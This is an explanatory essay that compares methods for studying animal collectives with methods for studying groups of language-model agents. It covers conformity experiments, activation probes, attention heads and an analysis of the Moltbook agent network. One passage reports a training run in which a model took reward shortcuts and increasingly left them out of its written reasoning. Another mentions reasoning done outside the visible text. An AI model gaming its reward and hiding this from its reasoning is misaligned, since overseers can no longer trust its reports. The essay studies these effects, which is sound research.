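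Arbitrary labels had a larger effect. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", conformity to a wrong majority from "Group Green" fell to 4.2%. Telling a model that it belongs to a group therefore seems to be enough to change its answers, even if it doesn't recognize its own family's writing. Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7% when no labels were given, and it made most differences between groups too small to distinguish from chance.

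A researcher who replays a message should keep the sender's label exactly as the agents would normally see it. Replacing "Claude agent" with "Agent 2", for example, could change how much the message influences its reader.

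## What access to internal states adds

A replay can show that a message changed an agent's answer, but not what happened inside the agent between reading and answering. The agent may have checked the argument and accepted it, or just repeated the conclusion. Biologists can rarely look inside an animal while it moves with its group. Anyone who has a language model's weights can save every number the model computes. But these numbers may be hard to interpret, and some may have no effect on what the agent does.

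### What researchers can read

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before, changes it and passes it on. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so it produces about 131 million activations for a context of 1,000 tokens, counting only what each layer passes on.

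Reading an agent's answer probabilities avoids much of the sampling noise in a replay. If a message raises an agent's chance of answering yes from 95% to 99%, a researcher who counts answers needs about 280 runs with the message and 280 without to detect the change reliably, while one who reads the probabilities needs only one run of each kind. This works best when the answer comes straight after the prompt. If the agent reasons first, its probability of saying yes depends on the reasoning it writes in that run, so the researcher again has to average over many runs.

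Written reasoning is the third source, and the easiest to understand. Access to all three varies.

| Who | Written reasoning | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside user of a closed model | Often only a summary, or nothing | Sometimes | No |

A summary of a model's reasoning can differ from the original in tone as well as length. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that the rude remarks appeared in the summaries but not in the raw reasoning. The raw text may also be incomplete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning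 outside the written sequence, where only someone with access to the activations could study it.

### Recording from animals in groups

Biologists can record neurons in interacting animals, though usually in only one animal at a time, as *A perspective on neuroethology* points out. In *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats*, Forli and Yartsev (2023) recorded wirelessly from Egyptian fruit bats flying freely in groups of six or seven. Over 46 sessions, they recorded 254 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents location.

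About half of all flights ended close to another bat. To find neurons that responded to company, Forli and Yartsev compared flights to occupied and empty landing spots, and excluded neurons whose activity might have changed because the bat flew differently. Of the 135 neurons they could analyse, 31 fired differently depending on whether the spot was occupied. When they tested for the presence of one particular bat, 58 of 142 neurons fired differently. They also moved a polystyrene ball between landing spots, and most of the neurons that responded to a bat did not respond to the ball. This is strong evidence that some neurons represent companions, but the recordings of social flights came from only three bats and covered a tiny fraction of each brain.

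Other studies have similar limits. *Structure, Dynamics, and Neural Codes in a Bat Social Network* covers 14 bats that lived in groups of five to ten, with neural recordings from five of the bats. *Meso-Py* (2023) reports simultaneous imaging of the cortex in 35 pairs of mice, but the mice's heads were fixed in place.

*A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions* describes simultaneous brain recordings from pairs of bats, with four kinds of signal ranging from the firing of single neurons to the combined activity of many. The bats spent some sessions together in one chamber and others apart in identical chambers. In some of the separate sessions, both bats heard the same recorded calls. If their brain activity rose and fell together in those sessions, the sound would be a shared cause. Researchers who find similar activations in two copies of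 a model that read the same prompt need the same control, in which the copies read the prompt but don't interact.

### A virtual swarm for a real locust

Researchers can also learn about an animal's internal processing by controlling what it sees. Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues built a virtual reality in which a real juvenile locust walked freely among computer-generated ones (*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, *Science*, 2025).

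Density and order tend to rise together in a real swarm, so it is hard to tell which makes a locust march with the others. In the virtual swarm, the researchers could set them separately. They completed 421 trials, combining densities of 1 to 64 locusts per square metre with order values from 0 to 1. The real locusts aligned much better with highly ordered swarms, while density made no significant difference.

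Another experiment tested whether locusts follow the rule in the flocking model of Vicsek and colleagues, in which each particle adopts the average heading of its neighbours. Sayin and colleagues placed a locust between two virtual bands that marched in the same direction. A locust that copied headings would have marched alongside them. Instead, the 50 locusts mostly turned towards one band or the other.

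Sayin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each visible neighbour produces a bump of activity on a ring of nerve cells. The bumps compete, and the result sets the locust's direction. The researchers inferred this model from behaviour and did not record from the nerve cells. They note that nobody has yet described the circuits that locusts use to pursue neighbours. Showing a locust a virtual swarm is like replaying an AI agent's interaction with an edited message, because the researcher controls the input in both cases. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also record the activations.

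### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property from activations. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) suggests using probes to measure traits such as an agent's attitude to risk. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + b

Here a₁ to a_k are the activations at one layer and token. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples with known labels, then tests the probe on new examples.

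Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a planner registered a verifier's objection. A probe that distinguishes contexts with an objection from contexts without one will probably be very accurate, but that is weak evidence, because the two texts contain different words and the activations will reflect this even if the objection plays no part in the plan. A more informative probe would look for something the agent would have to infer because it is not stated in the text.

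An agent may represent a property without using it. Researchers can test this by changing the agent's activations and observing the output. They can add numbers that stand for the property, remove them, or block the route by which they reach the answer. The same problem arises with animals. Sayin and colleagues found that locusts reared alone turned to follow moving dots at least as readily as locusts reared in groups, but only those reared in groups marched with a virtual swarm. Both kinds of locust could follow visual motion, so that ability apparently did not produce the marching.

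*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes interpretable features extracted from agents' training runs, some of which correlated strongly with outcomes. But certain features that looked helpful made people perform worse when they used them, and the causal role of most features remains untested.

### Agents that give in to a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for a fact that nobody had stated. They asked agents to complete sentences such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, an agent has to work out that the country is Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Neither Spain nor Italy appeared in the conversation.

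Ni and Zou read the bridge from the activations at the point where the second answer began. One method, the logit lens, treats the activations h of a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into a score for every token. The other, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies them by a matrix J, which contains the average effect of small changes at that layer on the last one:

logit lens: scores = W × norm(h)

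Jacobian lens: scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the matrix the model uses to produce its output, and norm rescales the numbers. Ni and Zou measured how often a word for the original bridge ranked among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control bridge. The table shows the Jacobian lens results for agents that gave in to three peers.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Original bridge, above control | Same, with the agent's first answer hidden |
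|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In the first three models, agents often still represented Spain when they said Rome. They also represented Italy, more strongly than agents that had kept their answer after a peer merely mentioned Rome. This is good evidence that the agents that said Rome processed the peers' answer and didn't just copy a word.

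It is weaker evidence of dissent, because the question was still in the context and the last column suggests that a model can work out the bridge from the question alone. An agent that had fully accepted Rome might still represent Spain, just as someone who reads "Sagrada Familia" may think of Spain whatever they are about to say. Ni and Zou are careful to call the bridge a represented premise, not a belief.

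Further experiments tested whether the premise affected the answer. Adding the bridge's direction to the activations returned agents to their original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the bridge was about as easy to read in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. These interventions were exploratory, and a different strength or layer might have worked for Gemma.

Failing to find something in a model's internal states is no more conclusive than finding it. In an earlier test with multiple-choice questions, a coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. At a layer chosen in advance, the agent's own letter did not rank first in any of 1,000 cases, even though the agents were known to prefer it. Someone using the logit lens would likewise have concluded that the bridge had almost vanished from the middle layers, because the lens gave scores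 of only 0.00 to 0.06 for the first three models.

Hiding the first answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B conformed from 8% to 89%, so the visible answer had apparently kept it from conforming. The two columns of readings for this model therefore describe largely different sets of questions and are hard to compare.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Reading an agent's probabilities can show when it made a decision. Batra and colleagues ran debates and took cases in which an agent changed its answer after reading what its peers wrote. They then forced the agent to answer before it had written any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answer after reconsidering alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

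In many debate turns, the agent leaned towards its new answer before it wrote a justification. Batra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often elaborates a decision the model has already made. But when they inserted reasoning about a different question before the forced answer, the gap between debate and solitary reconsideration shrank from 43.0 to 4.6 percentage points. Neutral filler of the same length had little effect, so what an agent writes after reading a message can still change its early choice.

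Training can make written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the model's reasoning influenced its reward. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If shortcuts also increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

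In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Someone studying a group might conclude that agents have stopped relying on each other's answers when they have only stopped mentioning it.

### Synergy between the parts of one model

Riedl applied information measures to groups of agents, and researchers can also apply them to the parts of a model. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. They recorded the size of each head's output over 100 generated tokens, for prompts from six kinds of task. For every pair of heads, they then calculated how much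 information about the pair's future was redundant and how much was synergistic.

Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while those in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. Riedl and Rosas compare this pattern to the human cortex, where interactions are mostly redundant in sensory and motor areas and mostly synergistic in regions linked to higher cognition. In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

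To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell much further than when they added noise to random or redundant heads. Adding noise to redundant heads did the least damage, as expected if other heads carry the same information.

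Riedl and Rosas describe the core of synergistic heads as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. The tests show that these heads are important, but it is less clear that synergy is the reason. Most of them are in the middle layers, whereas the random heads used for comparison came from the whole model. Comparing them with less synergistic heads in the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from that of position. The measure covers only pairs of heads, and it uses the size of a head's output but not its content.

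### From single agents to a group

Even a complete record of every agent's activations does not include a measure of the group. In Riedl's guessing game, no agent could see the others' guesses, so a researcher could not have read the group's total from any one agent's activations. Riedl and Rosas stress that theory does not determine which parts, target or time scale to use. A researcher has to choose a group variable and test it, whether the data are headings, messages or activations.

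The choice is easier when the agents are copies of one model. Because copies share weights, each position in the list of activations has the same role in every copy, and a researcher can average or subtract the lists directly. Two bats' brains don't match neuron by neuron in this way, and neither do two different language models. The average needs a baseline from copies that have had no contact, as the average of text embeddings does.

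Probabilities give a simpler group measure, the expected average vote. Suppose five agents all vote yes, so that order is 1. If each had a 99% chance of voting yes, the group would nearly always be unanimous. If each had a 55% chance, all five would vote yes only 5% of the time. With yes scored as +1 and no as −1, the expected average vote is 0.98 in the first group and 0.10 in the second, a difference that can't be calculated from the single recorded vote.

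Batra and colleagues cite several 2026 studies that look for group properties in activations, including signs of collusion, compromised agents and coalitions. Riedl and Rosas propose a link between the two levels, though it is only a conjecture so far. They predict that people who are good at reasoning about other minds will write messages that engage a model's synergistic core differently.

### Message or prior

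Internal access is most useful for finding out why agents agree. Suppose three agents vote yes after a colleague recommends yes. A researcher reads each agent's probability of yes before the message, after it, and after it with attention to the message blocked. Blocking attention prevents later computations from using the message. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Before the message | After the message | After, with the message blocked | Likely source of the yes |
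|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 95% | Its own prior |
| B | 20% | 90% | 21% | The message |
| C | 20% | 90% | 88% | Reconsidering, or a route left open |

The log shows three identical votes, but only B's depended on the message. C needs another test, in which the agent reconsiders without receiving a message. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that start from the same first answer and then reconsider alone, see their peers' positions, or see both the positions and the reasoning behind them.

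Blocking attention to peers' messages can leave another route open for their influence. When Batra and colleagues blocked it, nearly all of the measured influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma. About a fifth remained in Qwen3.5-9B, because most of its layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary that blocking attention does not affect. Someone who assumed that attention was the only route would have attributed that fifth to the agent's own prior.

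The first reading must also be taken before the agents interact. By the third round of a discussion, an agent's 95% confidence may already reflect what it read in the first two rounds, so treating it as a prior would hide the other agents' influence. Batra and colleagues' runs in which agents reconsidered alone avoid this problem. Compared with those runs, debate made unanimous wrong answers more common by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

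## Evolutionary function and the interpretation of group measures

Researchers often interpret a high value on a measure of an animal group as good for the animals. Cavagna and colleagues found correlations that spanned whole starling flocks and concluded that these let a flock respond to a falcon as a unit. But they did not measure how flocks responded to attacks, how quickly a change of course spread, or how many birds survived. They filmed the starlings before the birds settled for the night, during what their paper calls "an apparently purposeless dance". The supposed benefit depends on the evolutionary assumption that birds in a responsive flock are more likely to survive, so natural selection favours this way of flying.

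That assumption is reasonable for starlings, which falcons hunt. A researcher who finds near-perfect agreement in a group of AI agents needs some other basis for calling it good or bad.

### What a behaviour is for

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour. When a starling turns, the questions are what triggers the turn and how the bird's body carries it out (causation), how the ability develops in a young bird (ontogeny), how it helps the bird survive (survival value), and how it arose among the starling's ancestors (evolution). Biologists call causation and ontogeny proximate explanations, and survival value and evolution ultimate ones. Taborsky (2014) writes that the four questions have guided behavioural biologists for five decades, though partly because biologists misunderstood Tinbergen's aims.

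Polarization, correlation length and transfer entropy help answer the question of causation. They provide no direct evidence of function, which many biologists and philosophers define as the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. A heart's function is to pump blood, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. The sound it makes is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful. By this definition, fast response is the function of long-range correlation only if starlings fly as they do because responding fast helped their ancestors survive.

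Romanczuk and Daniels (2022) write in *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* that physics is not well suited to settling questions about evolutionary function. Biologists have studied both mechanisms and evolution, but *Towards an integrative approach to understanding collective behaviour in caterpillars* describes the two lines of research as largely distinct. Pawel Romanczuk and Valentin Lecheval name the gap between them as one of the field's main challenges in a perspective paper summarized in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Dear Physics*. Herbert-Read suggests connecting them by selectively breeding animals for how strongly they respond to others and measuring how much of the difference their offspring inherit. Such an experiment could show that selection can change the trait, but not that predators changed it in the past.

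Computer simulations of evolution can test whether a proposed benefit would be enough to produce a behaviour. In *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement* (Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec, 2016), simulated prey faced several kinds of predation at once. The results suggest that prey may evolve to move in parallel only if some pressures drive them together and others drive them apart. If so, knowing that a species is hunted is not enough to explain why its groups move in parallel.

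### Group adaptations and by-products

A trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. George Williams illustrated this in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* by contrasting a herd of fast deer with a fast herd of deer. Each deer may run fast because faster individuals escaped predators more often, which makes the herd fast only as a by-product. The herd's speed would be a group adaptation if it had evolved because fast herds did better than slow ones.

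*Baboon travel progressions as a “social spandrel” in collective animal behaviour* describes the order in which chacma baboons walked as probably a spandrel, a feature that arises as a side effect of something else. The order seemed to arise because baboons stayed near their usual companions, not because it protected vulnerable members of the troop.

Klamser and Romanczuk (2021), in *Collective predator evasion*, used a simulation to separate what benefits a school of prey from what evolves. The 400 simulated prey tended to align with their neighbours and fled from a predator that moved twice as fast. The school was disordered when alignment was weak and highly polarized when it was strong. Near the boundary between these two states, the correlation between neighbours' deviations was highest and the predator caught the fewest prey. These two results alone would probably suggest that strong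 correlation helped the prey respond.

To test this explanation, Klamser and Romanczuk repeated each attack on a school that had the same positions and velocities but did not flee. They then calculated what share of captures fleeing had prevented:

escape ratio = 1 − captures when prey flee / captures when prey do not flee

If the predator catches 15 fleeing prey and 20 that do not flee, the escape ratio is 0.25. This ratio was highest in strongly ordered schools, not at the boundary. The predator caught few prey near the boundary because of how the school was arranged in space, not because of the high correlation there. Prey were further apart near the boundary, and wider spacing went with fewer captures.

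Klamser and Romanczuk then let the strength of alignment evolve. Prey that the predator caught less often had more offspring, which inherited their alignment with small random changes. The population settled at an alignment strength of about 4.4, well above the boundary at about 0.9, whether it started at 0, 5 or 10. Near the boundary, the more strongly aligned individuals gathered in denser parts of the school, where each was less likely to be attacked, so selection quickly pushed the population towards stronger alignment. The prey ended up aligning more strongly than was best for escaping. The model covers only predation, but the main results held when the researchers changed the predator's behaviour and let the prey vary their speed.

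Biologists disagree about how often selection between groups can overcome this kind of conflict. Supporters of multi-level selection argue that competition between groups can shape behaviour alongside competition within them. Romanczuk and Daniels reply that selection among individuals plays a considerable role in most, if not all, animals. They add that, according to mathematical work, what evolves under such selection generally differs from what is best for the group. Klamser and Romanczuk consider group-level adaptation more plausible among close relatives, such as members of an ant colony.

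### Where a function for AI agents could come from

Engineers already copy animal groups, and Science of Intelligence's *AI and new sensing tools are reshaping collective animal behavior research* lists robot swarms for search and rescue among the expected applications. A robot that follows a starling's rule does not inherit the evolutionary reasons starlings follow it, so the robot's function must have another source. The same applies to groups of language-model agents, whose function has at least five possible sources.

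| Possible source of function | What decides whether a behaviour persists | Does it resemble selection between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | The designer's intention | No |
| User's task | The user's satisfaction with the result | Only if results determine which groups people keep |
| Training one model alone | Reward for that model's answers | No |
| Training several agents together | Reward for what the agents do together | Yes, if they share the reward |
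| Engineers' choice between designs | Performance of whole groups in tests | Yes |

A designer who adds a verifier to a team intends it to catch mistakes. That intention gives the verifier a purpose but does not ensure that it catches mistakes. A user's task provides a standard for judging the result, and that standard may differ from what the designer intended.

Training is closer to natural selection because it changes a model's weights in whatever way earns more reward. Most training has rewarded models for their individual answers. Suppose people rate a chatbot more highly when it agrees with them, so it learns to be agreeable. Ten copies of that chatbot may later reach consensus quickly. Their consensus would be a by-product in Williams's sense, because the chatbot was rewarded for agreeing with a person and never for working well in a group of copies.

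In *MAPoRL* (2025), Chanwoo Park and colleagues trained several language models as a team. The models answered a question separately and then discussed it over several turns. A verifier scored both the answers and the discussion, with extra reward for correcting and persuading others, and the models learned from these scores together. The researchers found that training models individually was not enough to make them collaborate effectively. If discussion in such a team becomes more persuasive or more critical, researchers have a record of the reward that favoured the change, whereas biologists almost never have such a record for a flock.

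Sharing weights also affects whether individuals and groups can conflict. In the prey simulation, strongly aligned individuals left more offspring than their neighbours. When copies share weights, a training step changes all of them at once, so no copy can leave more descendants than another. If the reward also depends only on the team's result, a copy cannot gain at the team's expense, but if each copy earns a reward for its own result, training can still favour behaviour that harms the team, such as taking the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones.

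Engineers also select whole groups when they compare several designs and keep the best, as in Dochkina's comparison of coordinators, sequences and shared memories. This favours designs that do well on whatever the test measures, but it can also favour lucky ones. Suppose ten designs each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any task, and an engineer tries each design on ten tasks. There is a 43% chance that at least one design will succeed on eight or more, and the engineer may keep it for features that made no difference. The fact that an engineer chose a design is therefore only weak evidence that any particular feature of it is useful.

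### The same agreement in two tasks

Suppose five agents must each choose between two date formats for a shared program, which works only if they all choose the same one. In a second task, the five check a plan that contains a mistake, and one objection is enough to stop the plan. An agent working alone picks the first format 60% of the time and spots the mistake 60% of the time. The table compares five agents that decide independently with five that all copy the first agent.

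| How agents decide | Average order | All use one format | At least one spots the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.40 | 9% | 99% |
| By copying the first agent | 1 | 100% | 60% |

Order is again the size of the average vote, and it has the same value in both tasks. Perfect order means success in the first task, where the agents need a common convention, but in the second it means that four of the five checks were wasted.

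Independent checking can be worse than copying, because agents also object to some sound plans. If one objection is enough to stop a plan and each agent objects to 10% of sound plans, five independent agents will stop 41% of them, while five agents will stop 10% if the other four copy the first. Which arrangement is better depends on how common mistakes are and how much harm a missed one does.

Fish face a similar choice. When one fish startles, the alarm can spread through the school. According to Romanczuk and Daniels, it spreads fastest when the school is at the transition between small local alarms and alarms that reach everyone. But when predators are rare, most alarms may be false, and a less sensitive school does better. Fish adjust their sensitivity mainly by changing how densely they swim. High sensitivity can also be harmful when individuals have unreliable information or conflicting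 interests, so even for animals a stronger group response is not always an advantage.

### Moltbook compared with human social networks

Real groups of agents often have no agreed purpose, so a researcher who wants to assess their function has to choose one. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) assessed Moltbook against the purposes of human social networks. Moltbook meets a standard definition of a social network site because its users have profiles, list their connections and can browse those of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether it also does what such sites do for people, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026.

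| What people use a social network for | What happened on Moltbook |
|---|---|
| Discussing their own posts | In 91.4% of threads, the author never commented |
| Replying to comments | In 85.6% of threads, no comment received a reply |
| Exchanges in both directions | 3.3% of links between agents were mutual |
| Picking out good contributions | 97.3% of comments received no upvotes |
| Discussing a particular topic | 92.5% of communities with enough posts to analyse mixed nearly all topics |
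| Finding others with the same interests | 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network but not the function. They acknowledge small exceptions, including a few communities that stayed on topic and about 0.5% of threads with some real back-and-forth.

The evidence that most agents did not hold conversations is fairly strong, because several measures support it. However, the site's interface did not return all nested comments, and the researchers collected complete threads for only 7,243 heavily discussed posts, so some threads may look flatter than they were. The comparisons with people are weaker. The study contrasts Moltbook's 3.3% with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is the share of follower relationships that are mutual and doesn't measure replies. Software trained on human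 debates also found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they responded to, but the researchers did not report its results for ordinary human comments, which may often lack such a connection too.

Whether Moltbook failed also depends on whose goals we use to judge it. One community, m/general, held 63% of all posts, and 64% of the posts there were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These commands contributed nothing to conversation, but they may have done exactly what the agents' owners wanted.

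Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend that future studies use "function-level metrics" such as reciprocity instead of counts of posts and comments. Reciprocity is more informative about conversation than a count is, but both describe structure. A forum where experts answer strangers' questions could work well with almost no reciprocity. Low reciprocity is a failure only if the agents are supposed to form mutual relationships.

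To look for causes, Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instruction files, which agents normally fetched every 30 minutes and followed step by step. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. For most of the period, the steps did not include checking for replies to one's own posts, which may be why so few authors returned. A later version made this the top priority, but the share of threads in which authors took part did not rise in the remaining four days of data.

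Some of these before-and-after comparisons are less convincing. After the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, such posts fell by 83%. But their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts fell by about 79% over the same period. The ban can therefore explain only a small part of the drop.

### Measures without a claim about function

A researcher can avoid these disputes by using a measure only to describe structure. Physicists measure order in magnets without asking what the order is for, and biologists often do the same with animals. Romanczuk and Daniels report that the benefits of synchronized flashing in fireflies are still uncertain. Klamser and Romanczuk say that the function of milling in wild fish is unclear, and they cite experiments suggesting that fish mill in laboratories largely because of the tank walls. The rotation measure describes a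 mill accurately whether or not milling has a function.

Used in this way, a measure can show that two groups differ, that a group changed after an update, or that a model of its behaviour makes correct predictions. It can also refute a factual claim. For example, Moltbook's flat threads are good evidence against the claim that its agents typically hold long conversations, whatever the site is for. But it cannot support the claim that one group is healthier, better coordinated or more successful than another. That claim requires a stated purpose and a separate measurement of how well each group achieves it.

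In a weaker sense, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do, regardless of how the part came to be there. Researchers can test this contribution directly in agents. Eichhorn and colleagues' message board had such a function for Gemini 4 Argon agents because it improved their predictions.

It is harder to show that a property such as order, correlation or synergy contributes to success. Researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else the same, as Klamser and Romanczuk did when they stopped their prey from fleeing. Comparing successful and unsuccessful groups is easier but provides weaker evidence, and it may reveal no simple relationship. In Riedl's guessing game, for example, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own.
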